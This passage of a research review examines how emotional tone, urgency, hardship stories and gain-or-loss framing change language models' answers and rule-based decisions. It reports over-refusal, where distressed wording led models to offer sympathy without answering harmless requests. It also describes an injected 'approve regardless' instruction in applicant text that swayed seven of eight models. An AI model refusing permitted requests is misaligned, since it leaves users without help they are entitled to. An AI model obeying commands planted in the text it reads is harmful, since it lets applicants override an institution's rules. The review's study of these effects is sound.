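where *rᵢₖ* is that score and *r̄ᵢ* the mean over the six emotions. An emotion that led to the right answer thus counts about 2.7 times as much as one that did not. The network learns to predict these weights from the content of the question, and on a new question the language model receives only the highest-ranked emotion.

On the five benchmarks with training data, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that emotional wording is a weak signal whose effect depends on the question. That may be right, but the average of six emotions is easy to beat. A network that only learned to avoid the most harmful emotion on each benchmark would also beat it. Comparing EmotionRL with the best single emotion, chosen on the training questions, would better test whether the choice has to vary by question.

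### Models that react more strongly

Some models do react strongly to hostile or flattering text. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked four models 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, in seven tones. The flattering version told the model that it was "never wrong", while one of the threatening versions was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives average accuracy over ten runs:

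| Model | Neutral | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Dobariya and Kumar speculate that tone affects how much hidden reasoning a model does before it answers. Their neutral prompt had no introductory text, so the longer threats and flattery could also have distracted the models. The models were told to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which left them little chance to correct their reasoning in the visible answer.

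These losses are consistent with the results of Joshi and colleagues, who tested frontier models and averaged over five of them. The average change can be near zero while one model loses accuracy and another gains. Dobariya and Kumar's models were cheaper and most are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current chatbots, but they show that each model's stability has to be tested separately.

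This experiment also shows how small samples can mislead. The first version, *Mind Your Tone* (2025), had only 50 questions, and GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar reran the 50-question test with ten repetitions, the scores were 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones.

In *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*, Gozzi and Fallucchi tested five small models on seven language tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, using joyful, angry, fearful and flat ("apathetic") prompts. Average scores were 58.1% for joy, 56.4% for the flat tone, 56.0% for anger and 53.6% for fear. The low average for fear may not reflect a specific effect of fear, because three of the 35 combinations of model and task account for about nine-tenths of the net gap between fear and the flat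 tone. In the largest drop, Llama 3.2 went from 72.2% with the flat tone to 21.2% with fear on a task with two possible answers.

Guessing would score about 50% on such a task, so worse reasoning alone should not lower a model's score to 21%. A program scored the replies by searching for the expected labels. Most likely, the fearful prompt led this model, the smallest of the five, to answer in a form the program did not accept. The wording would then have affected the format of the model's answers rather than its judgment.

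Other tests have found small or irregular effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on philosophy questions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect on any task. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and that its effect was hard to predict. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* (NeurIPS 2025) compared neutral, supportive and threatening prompts by grading whole answers. Neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, and both other tones made quality more variable. Because the grades combined accuracy with qualities such as depth and creativity, this does not necessarily mean that factual accuracy varied more.

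### Urgency and deadlines

Few controlled tests of urgent wording exist, and tests of a plea such as "lives depend on it" are even harder to find. The clearest experiment on urgency alone is in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which gave six open models 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The added sentence shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets. On the science questions, it rose by about 3 to 4 points for three models and barely changed for the others.

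Shortening an answer for a user in a hurry is reasonable, and here it did not reduce accuracy. But shorter advice about a danger might leave out a warning sign, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would not show the omission.

*Green Shielding* (2026) added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to medical exam questions. This changed about 13% of answers on each of two benchmarks. Rewriting the case in the first person, as a patient would tell it, changed about as many (15% and 13%). How much of this is due to emotion depends on how often answers change when the same question is repeated, but the result is a reason not to rely on average accuracy alone.

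Urgent wording had a clearer effect on a decision without an answer key. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated with each other under a time limit. Some received a countdown at every turn, and others received only a reminder that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The reminder led to more completed deals than the countdown, although it didn't include the time remaining. This shows that urgent words can affect a decision more than the exact time left. It does not show an error, because the deadline was real and hurrying was appropriate.

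### Comfort in place of an answer

A distressed user can also receive no useful answer. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed first-person statements of distress before harmless and harmful requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it failed to address the request, even if it offered sympathy. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5.7% to 22.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 18.2% to 21.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, though the increase for Llama amounts to only a few requests.

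Both models still refused almost all harmful requests, whereas earlier studies that Miao and colleagues cite found that stressful text could make models comply with more of them. Miao and colleagues also found that distress shifted the models' internal activations for harmless requests slightly towards refusal. When they reversed part of this shift by activation steering, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 22.9% to 18.8%, so the shift accounts for only part of the problem.

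For a frightened person with a medical question, reassurance without an answer could be as harmful as a wrong answer. Most of the accuracy experiments could not have found this failure, because their prompts ask the model to choose from a few listed options. Both models are small, so similar tests on larger ones would be needed to show whether the problem is common in the chatbots most people use.

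### What accuracy leaves out of a risk judgment

An emotional sentence is unlikely, given the benchmark results, to seriously disrupt a strong model's knowledge or calculations. A risk judgment also depends on a threshold, such as how likely a heart attack must be before the model recommends an ambulance. Frightened wording could lower that threshold without changing the diagnosis the model ranks as most likely. Even on yes-or-no questions about danger, accuracy can stay the same if the extra hits and false alarms cancel out, as in the earlier signal-detection example.

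Benchmarks also contain many questions that a strong model answers the same way almost every time, and these answers are hard to change. If emotional wording reduced the odds of a particular answer by 40% on every question, an answer that the model normally gives 99% of the time would fall to 98.3%, but one that it gives 50% of the time would fall to 37.5%. Borderline risks, where a reasonable adviser could go either way, resemble the second case.

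Average accuracy is also a poor measure of consistency. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, worded to suggest either the right answer or a wrong one. The models had strong average accuracy but almost never answered a question correctly under every wording. The benchmark tests suggestion, not emotion, but the same gap could exist for emotional wording. Accuracy also depends on the format of exam questions. In *Green Shielding*, hiding the answer options lowered accuracy on one medical benchmark by 22.2%, and people who ask about their own symptoms do not supply options.

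A study of GPT-4o mini suggests that emotional wording may affect judgments without an answer key much more than factual answers. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure text to factual questions changed accuracy by about 2% or less. Patel and colleagues also added similar text to requests for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, and compared each reply with the reply to the neutral request. For arguments, the feedback was more positive than the neutral reply in 66% of comparisons when the added text was joyful and model-written, but in only 22% when it was insecure; 50% would mean no effect. The evidence is weak, because the same model wrote most of the emotional text, gave the feedback and judged which reply was more positive,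 and they ran no significance tests. But asking whether a plan is safe calls for a similar evaluation, so an insecure user and a cheerful one could receive different verdicts on the same plan.

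## Hardship stories in decisions governed by rules

Many institutions decide cases by written rules that leave little room for discretion. A lender may refuse every applicant below a certain credit score, however good the reason for the low score. If a sad story changes a language model's decision in such a case, the model has made an error, because the rule determines the correct answer. *The Paradox of Robustness*, by Chun and Elkins, tests for this error and provides the strongest evidence so far that a model's decisions can withstand emotional wording.

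In Chun and Elkins's mortgage case, the model acts as a loan underwriter. The lender requires a credit score of at least 680, debt payments of no more than 40% of income, and a stated income within 5% of the documented one. The applicant has proof of the stated income and spends 38.5% of income on debt payments, but has a credit score of 672, eight points too low. The model should therefore refuse the loan, whether the application comes with a hardship story or with the passage about a botanical garden. For the positive control, Chun and Elkins raised the applicant's score to 700, so the model should approve the loan.

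### Nine cases and eight models

The mortgage case is one of nine, three each from grade appeals, lending and hospital triage. The table shows the drift in approvals or, for triage, the drift in decisions to give the patient priority.

| Case | Main facts | Correct decision | Drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late exam | Appeal 48 hours late, no documents | Deny | 0.0 |
| Missed final | Letter from a roommate | Deny | 0.0 |
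| Failed upload | System log confirms the failure | Approve | −1.6 |
| Mortgage | Score 672, debt payments 38.5% of income | Deny | +0.4 |
| Small-business loan | Score 710, debt payments 45.2% of income | Deny | +0.4 |
| Refinancing | Score 695, debt payments 32.1% of income | Approve | 0.0 |
| Breathing complaint | Blood oxygen 96%, pulse 88, alert | Wait | −3.1 |
| General malaise | Blood oxygen 98%, pulse 75, alert | Wait | 0.0 |
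| Visible distress | Blood oxygen 89%, pulse 110, anxious | Prioritise | +0.1 |

Each case had 18 versions, for a total of 162 prompts. The passages came at three levels of intensity and in fluent or broken English. One fluent appeal begins "I am pleading for your compassion in reviewing this case", and its broken counterpart begins "Please help. Very bad time." The eight models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3-32B, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama. Most were small or cheap even in February 2026, when Chun and Elkins ran the main experiment. They requested 20 replies per condition at a temperature of 0.7 and obtained 16,564 valid responses.

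Overall drift was −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The result passes the equivalence test because the whole interval lies within the margin of 3 points either way. None of the nine cases showed a significant drift, and more intense stories had no larger effect than mild ones.

Individual decisions also rarely changed. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), moving from refusal to approval in 88 and from approval to refusal in 106. These counts allow a more precise estimate of drift than the published interval, which is about as wide as an unmatched comparison would give. An unmatched comparison gives a wider interval because it includes the large differences between cases that a model should always refuse and cases that it should always approve. The matched pairs give a drift of −0.3 points, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to +0.1.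 That precision applies only to these nine cases and eight models, and nine cases are a small sample of what institutions decide.

Chun and Elkins also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no effect predicted the data 18.7 times as well as a hypothesis of effects the size of those seen in people, and 6.2 times as well as a hypothesis of much smaller effects. The data are therefore strong evidence against a large effect of emotional stories and more modest evidence against a small one.

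The models passed the positive control 82.2% of the time, so they usually changed their decision when a relevant fact changed. In an earlier run with six models at a temperature of zero, the pass rate was about 84% whether the passage was emotional or neutral, so the stories did not stop the models from responding to the new fact.

In two of the nine cases, however, the models failed the positive control about half the time, so their stability in those cases is poor evidence that they can resist emotion.

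### Taking away the help

The prompt helped the models a great deal. Its instructions were to decide strictly by the rules, consider only admissible facts and cite the rule behind each decision. The story appeared in a separate block after the facts, and each set of rules included a statement that such stories could not justify a favourable decision. A model could have passed by following these instructions, without any wider ability to set emotion aside.

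Chun and Elkins tested this explanation by changing parts of the experiment one at a time:

| Change | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the story (three open models) | −2.7 | −5.8 to +0.4 |
| Story placed among the facts | +2.3 | Includes zero |
| No field for listing the facts ignored | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 |
| Answer in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
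| Reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
| Ambiguous cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |

In the first row, the prompt called the story an "applicant statement" and gave no guidance on how to treat it. The small shift was towards refusal, whereas a sympathetic reader would lean towards approval. Chun and Elkins also removed the rules that bar hardship stories and again found no significant shift. The field in the third row had required a model to list the inadmissible facts it had ignored, which might have prompted it to ignore them. Dropping that field made no clear difference, and neither did letting the model reason in prose before it decided.

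Most of these intervals extend beyond 3 points, so by Chun and Elkins's own standard the variations do not establish stability. The intervals are probably too wide, though, for the same reason as in the main experiment, as the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 illustrate. Both models showed exactly zero drift in each of the nine cases, and the overall figure of −1.4 arose because some replies were invalid and dropped out unevenly across cases. Evidently, such models can apply a clear rule to an application with a hardship story without their extra reasoning giving the story more influence.

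Invalid replies are also a problem in the main experiment, where Mistral-7B lost about twice as many replies to neutral passages as to emotional ones. If the missing replies would have contained different decisions, the comparison for that model is biased, so Chun and Elkins treat its result as only suggestive.

### Cases with room for judgment

Three further cases were meant to be borderline. In the lending case, the applicant had a score of exactly 680 and narrowly met every other condition. The models approved the loan every time, which was correct because narrowly meeting a threshold is enough. The right decision was therefore unambiguous, so this case was very unlikely to reveal an effect of emotion. The average shift for the other two cases is about +3.8 points.

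One of those two concerned a patient with blood oxygen of 92%, a pulse of 118 and intermittent confusion. The first two readings just miss the thresholds for priority, so the decision depends on whether the confusion counts as new. The models prioritised the patient in 74% of replies. Distressed wording lowered this rate by 0.6 points, but the interval for that change, −11 to +11 points, is far too wide to call the models stable.

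The other was a grade appeal from a student who had finished 40% of an assignment. The rules require "substantial progress" but do not define it. The emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, the largest shift for any case in the study, although the interval (−1.5 to +17.9) includes zero. The increase came from two models, Llama-3-8B (up 50 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (up 37), so the other six must on average have moved slightly towards refusal. Chun and Elkins point out that one large shift is to be expected among so many comparisons, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for a larger test. The hypothesis is plausible, since a sympathetic reader could interpret "substantial progress" generously.

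The immigration cases gave a clearer result, although their rules were again mostly thresholds. One rule requires applicants to have been physically present in the country for at least 913 days, and another requires an asylum claim within 365 days. Over 9,449 responses, emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points. The increase is statistically significant but well inside the 3-point margin. The asylum case showed no drift, although its stories were the most harrowing in the study.

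Nearly all of the 0.8 points came from Llama-3-8B, whose approvals rose by 6.1 points (interval +3.2 to +8.7). Six of the eight models did not drift at all. Llama-3-8B also passed the positive control only 45% of the time in these cases, which suggests that it often failed to apply the rule in the first place. Mistral-7B passed only 41% of the time but hardly drifted. A model that applies rules badly may therefore be either easy to sway or rigid, so low drift alone does not show whether a model is competent.

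### A flip rate of 43%

Chun and Elkins also ran a small pilot with stories designed to be more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 27 of them, using three strategies: extreme emotion, hints of relevant evidence, and pressure from authority or other people. Each condition had only five replies. The drift of +0.6 points was not significant, but the reported flip rates were near 43%, about fifteen times the rate in the main experiment.

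The meaning of that number depends on how they formed the pairs. Their published procedure matches each emotional reply with a neutral reply from the same model to the same case. If the pilot followed it, the stories changed more than two decisions in five, and the changes mostly cancelled out. This is possible because Chun and Elkins checked that each story argued against the correct answer in its own case. Such stories would raise approvals where the model should refuse and lower them where it should approve.

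A mistake in the matching is more likely. Suppose the analysis had paired replies without regard to the case. About a third of all replies in the benchmark are approvals, because three of the nine cases deserve one. Two unrelated replies would then disagree with probability

*2 × 1/3 × 2/3* ≈ 44%,

which is almost exactly the reported rate, even if every model gave the right answer every time. Recomputing the flips within each case, or reporting drift separately for the cases that deserve approval and those that do not, would settle the question. Until then the pilot supports no conclusion about persuasive stories.

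The earlier run at a temperature of zero has a similar problem. Chun and Elkins report 759 flips and a rate of 6.3%, but they divide by all 12,113 responses. Each pair contains two responses, so the rate per pair should be about 12.5%. Their figures for individual models fit this higher rate, as they imply flip rates between 8% and 20%. Random variation should be small at that temperature, so chance is a weaker explanation for these flips than for those in the main run. The evidence that average drift is near zero is therefore stronger than the evidence that each applicant's decision is stable, although the 2.9% in the main run is reassuring.

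### Are models a hundred times steadier than people?

Chun and Elkins estimate that the models were roughly 100 times less sensitive to framing than people are. They measure sensitivity with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

*h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂*.

The value for the models is 0.003. For people they use a range of 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.3 divided by 0.003 is 100.

A ratio like this is very unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. If the true drift were 1.7 points, at the edge of the published interval, *h* would be about 0.036 and people would be only eight times as sensitive. The narrower interval from the matched pairs still allows a ratio of about 20. The data support an effect much smaller than 0.3, but not any particular ratio.

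The human figures also come from different tasks. Two of the sources are meta-analyses of framing experiments, with average effects of about 0.31, and another is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, with an effect of about 1. No rule determined the answer in those experiments. Nobody gave people the mortgage case, and a human underwriter who saw 672 beside a minimum of 680 might refuse the loan just as reliably. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that a direct comparison would be stronger.

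They consider research on jurors the closest human parallel because courts, like their prompt, give instructions to disregard something. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it favored, and instructions to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reports that people who hear such evidence convict more often even when the admissible evidence is the same.

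The parallel is limited, because inadmissible evidence is often relevant to the verdict. A juror who hears of an illegally obtained confession learns something about whether the defendant is guilty but must disregard it, whereas a hardship story contains no information about whether 672 is more than 680. Jurors also have to decide whether the evidence is convincing enough, which leaves far more room for influence than comparing two numbers.

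Research on judges allows a fairer comparison, because experimenters have given the same case files to judges and language models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. One version of the defendant deeply regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while the other ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant, although these details had no bearing on the legal question, and they gave precedent less weight than the law requires. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done with the same case.

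The second comparison gave a different result for people. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a dispute over a car accident that 61 federal judges had already considered. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the other let the injured passenger collect the full $750,000. The experimenters made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the sympathetic party, but the judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time and GPT-5 did so every time.

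Sympathy swayed neither the people nor the model in that dispute, but they differed in how often they followed the law. People's sensitivity to a sympathetic story evidently varies with the case, so no single multiple can describe how much steadier models are. Sympathy does affect judges in some settings. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether judges follow the law or their feelings. Maroney, a critic of their conclusions, accepts in *Why Choose?* that their experiments are strong evidence that liking or disliking a party can sway rulings on purely legal questions.

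### How a written rule protects a decision

The simplest explanation for the stability is that a written rule makes the decision easy. The rule specifies which facts matter and reduces the rest to a comparison of two numbers. For a competent model, the mortgage decision would then be like an easy benchmark question, where the slight effect of emotional wording hardly shows, and the model would need no special resistance to emotion.

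Chun and Elkins suggest a stronger explanation, which they call structural decoupling. They propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to process the language of a story without letting it affect the decision. They also compared instruction tuning with a base model in a small test. They suggest looking for decoupling inside a model, for example by checking whether the story's words receive less attention than in a base model, but leave those tests to future work.

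The two explanations predict different results when the rule leaves room for judgment. If easy comparisons explain the stability, stories should have more influence in these cases. If models have learned to keep stories out of their decisions, the stability should persist. The grade appeal, which leaves "substantial progress" undefined, supports the first explanation, but only weakly, because six of the eight models did not become more lenient.

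The war-crimes appeal supports the second. The case left enough room for sympathy to influence experienced judges, but sympathy did not influence GPT-4o. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may have learned the official account of judging, in which judges apply the law and ignore everything else. A model that has learned this norm for judges may not apply it when advising a frightened user. The sympathetic details were also part of a case file, whereas a user pleads with the model directly.

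The models may also have memorised the answers. Thresholds such as a credit score of 680 are common in textbooks, and a model may have seen many similar loan applications refused. Chun and Elkins tested three models with unusual thresholds, including a credit score of 723, and found the same stability. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised particular numbers. They also argue that memorisation could not explain why the answers stayed the same under emotional wording. This argument is weak, because a memorised answer would also stay the same.

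The neutral passages were irrelevant, with some about weather or baseball, and this remains a weakness. Chun and Elkins answer that the irrelevance makes the test stricter, since a plea differs more from a weather report than from a calm personal statement. Their argument holds only if relevance and emotion push the model's decision in the same direction. A personal statement without documents might make an application look weaker while its emotion makes the model more lenient, and the two effects could cancel.

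The rules protected decisions much less against a direct order than against hardship stories. When Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless, the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost completely ignored the instruction, but the other seven models' approval rates rose by 47 to 70 percentage points. Hardship stories still had no measurable effect under these conditions. The models' resistance to these stories therefore does not come from a general tendency to follow the rules, and a lender could not infer from it that commands in an applicant's text are harmless.

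Chun and Elkins defend their structured prompts as realistic because lenders and similar institutions process applications as forms with separate fields, usually one application at a time. Their results make it reasonable to expect stable decisions in that setting, if the model also passes the positive control. The results do not extend to a person describing symptoms to a chatbot in free text. Such a message has no fields separating facts from expressions of fear, and researchers have found that a patient's tone can change a model's advice when no rule determines the answer.

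## The same probability worded as a gain or a loss

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's advice depends on whether the user states the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting one. In one scenario, the user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. No rule settles this decision, so the model has to weigh the odds. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end by asking what to do. They carry the same information, and neither contains an emotional word.

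The scenario belongs to a benchmark called FrameBench-HPS. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, from which Zhang and colleagues selected and refined 240, with 60 each in healthcare, finance, education or career, and legal or consumer matters. Each scenario appears with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), and each of these has a gain, a loss and a neutral version, making 2,880 prompts. Like the gain version, the neutral version states the chance of a positive outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss. Seven models answered each prompt once, at a temperature of zero. They recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

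### From "uncertain" to "no"

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Only 42 comparisons (0.63%) were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". Switching from gain to loss wording changed the answer from uncertain to "no" in 1,301 cases and from "yes" to uncertain in another 681. These two shifts towards caution make up 92% of all the changes. The published counts imply that loss wording raised the share of "no" answers by between 17 and 20 percentage points.

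Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.285 points on average. The rise was largest when success was unlikely:

| Chance of success | Rise in risk rating | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | 0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | 0.209 | +0.194 |
| 80% | 0.109 | −0.138 |

At 20%, the gain version gives a 20% chance of a good outcome and the loss version gives an 80% chance of missing it. A possible explanation for the move from "uncertain" to "no" is that the larger number makes the bad odds harder to overlook. The confidence ratings fit this shift, since at low odds the models were surer of their advice under loss wording, even though both versions contained the same information.

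GPT-4o-mini was by far the most sensitive model, changing its recommendation in 63.3% of comparisons. The other six averaged about 27%: Qwen3-VL-235B (21.6%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22.8%), Gemini 3 Flash (23.4%), GPT-4.1-mini (29.2%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.6%) and GPT-5 (33.4%).

A model's own risk score may not match what a reader notices in its reply. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote them or how the prompt was framed. On a five-point scale, replies to loss wording presented the action as riskier than replies to gain wording did (3.51 against 3.24) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). They did not sound significantly more certain. The raters agreed only moderately, and replies that repeated the user's odds could have revealed the frame to them. Even so, the ratings suggest that a user would see a difference in the advice.

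Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the 32.4% could be random variation. The follow-up test with repeated replies covered three of the models and 32 scenarios, rewritten in conversational language. Replies to the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons and replies to different wordings in 34.3%, so random variation accounts for about a fifth of the disagreement between wordings. The models again differed widely. When Zhang and colleagues matched each gain reply with one loss reply, the recommendation changed in 14.1% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

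### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to make the advice steadier on these 32 scenarios. The first, which they call probability canonicalization, replaces the user's sentence with one that states both a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of none. The second keeps the user's sentence but adds an instruction telling the model to work out both probabilities and disregard whether the user put them positively or negatively.

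| Condition | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.010 |
| Instruction to allow for framing | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.154 |

The first remedy works better because replacing the sentence makes the gain and loss messages identical. The remaining 6.7% is only variation in the model's answers to the same message. Any model would have passed this test, however sensitive it was to framing, so the result supports rewriting the input but doesn't show whether the models can disregard a frame.

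The instruction does test that, and it removed only about 40% of the disagreement above the repeat baseline. All three models can surely subtract 40 from 100, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle. The slanted sentence was still in the prompt and still affected the answer. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas while trying to keep the facts the same. This changed 28.6% of decisions on average, and simple instructions meant to fix the problem made the models more sensitive to wording.

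Rewriting the input would be harder with real messages. Software would have to find the probability and work out its complement, which is easy for a 90% chance of survival. But a 60% chance of full recovery does not mean a 40% chance of no improvement, because some patients recover partly. Many users give no number. The standard sentence also always put the good outcome first, which might bias all the answers in the same direction while keeping them consistent.

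Guidance on informing patients already recommends stating the probabilities of both the good and the bad outcome. IPDAS, which sets international standards for patient decision aids, asks for survival and death rates together. PIF, a British health-information organisation, gives the example of a treatment that succeeds for 97 of 100 patients and fails for 3.

A model can also write the opposite version itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses this approach to reduce demographic bias. On a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, models showed on average twice as much bias when the question was worded negatively. In the DeFrame method, the model answers the question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, drafts a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters,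 the method reduced the gap between the two frames by 92% and the bias by 93%.

The method may do less for advice about risk. The stereotype questions deliberately left out the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" was always correct. Anything that makes a model answer "unknown" more often will reduce both the bias and the gap. The gap also shrank unevenly. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 12.3 points to 0.2 in questions about disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 in questions about gender.

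### Consistent advice and good advice

A financial adviser who answered "uncertain" to every question would be consistent but useless. Zhang and colleagues warn that consistency is not the same as quality, and their scenarios rarely contain enough information to determine which recommendation is right.

The startup shows what is missing. Suppose that failure would cost the user the whole $8,000. With a 60% chance of success, the investment breaks even on average only if success brings a profit of

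*0.4 × $8,000 / 0.6* ≈ $5,333.

The message doesn't mention the profit or whether the user could cope with losing 40% of their savings, so "uncertain", followed by a question about both, is a sensible answer. If a model gives that answer under gain wording but answers "no" under loss wording, the loss wording has made the advice worse. In another scenario, the gain wording might make the advice worse, for example by keeping a model from rejecting a plainly bad bet. A changed answer shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, or is firmer or vaguer than the facts justify, but it doesn't show which.

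Stating both probabilities could therefore make a model settle on the worse of its two answers. To find out whether it does, researchers would need scenarios with enough detail about the stakes for experts to agree on an answer. Even without an agreed answer, consistency has some value, because two users with the same odds would no longer get different advice merely because one had read a success rate and the other a failure rate.

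### When loss wording encourages a gamble

In FrameBench-HPS, loss wording made models more cautious. In the disease problem used with people, loss wording instead makes them choose the gamble, and models show this pattern too. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models a choice between saving a third of what was at stake (600 people or some other quantity) for certain and gambling on saving all of it. The models answered without reasoning first. They chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

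The two results are compatible because the effect of loss wording on caution depends on what the negative words describe. Zhang and colleagues described the user's proposed action in negative terms and did not describe the alternative, so the action looked worse. In a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, loss wording turns the sure thing into a certain loss, and the gamble becomes the only way to avoid it.

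Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four of seven short cards about the options. The original wording stayed in the prompt, but one card described the outcomes as things kept and another as things lost, so a model could see both frames. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details on the cards also counted against the gamble, which could have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. Adding the other frame is evidently much less reliable than replacing the original sentence.

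Payne (2025) varied the language of the whole scenario in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*. Five models chose among three options with the same average payoff: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. The table shows how often they took the certain option.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
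| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Naval crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Payne concludes that models have absorbed different attitudes to risk from the language of sport, war and business. The table is consistent with that, but the gain and loss versions also differ in their facts. In the championship game, the coach's team is level in the gain version but 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. At that point half a point is worthless and an all-out attack makes sense. In the loss version of the career change, the person's industry is laying people off, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job. So these large differences can't be attributed to wording alone.

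Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation, with a starting point either at zero or below it. The models answered that they were indifferent in 396 of 400 replies, and Payne infers that the bias lies entirely in the language. However, the notation also defined the value of an outcome as the number of points gained, which replaced the curved value function of prospect theory with a straight line and made indifference the correct answer by definition. A second version, in which the models had to pick one option, is slightly better evidence for Payne's inference, because the stated value function does not determine which of the equally valued options to pick. Both models took the certain option in every valid reply, whatever the starting point.

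### Reasoning and conversational models

If framing works by making one answer feel more natural, a model that calculates first might resist it. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 against 3,500 for certain. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost exactly as someone maximising the average payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5, and changing the order of the options often changed their choice. Training in mathematics appears to account for much of the difference. For example, the standard chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models.

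Ge and colleagues also report that gain and loss framing hardly affected reasoning models and affected conversational models more than people. This result is harder to interpret because their loss version puts the word "lose" before each amount, and an 80% chance of losing 5,000 is a different gamble from an 80% chance of winning it. The experiment therefore compares attitudes to actual gains and losses, which a perfectly consistent person may treat differently.

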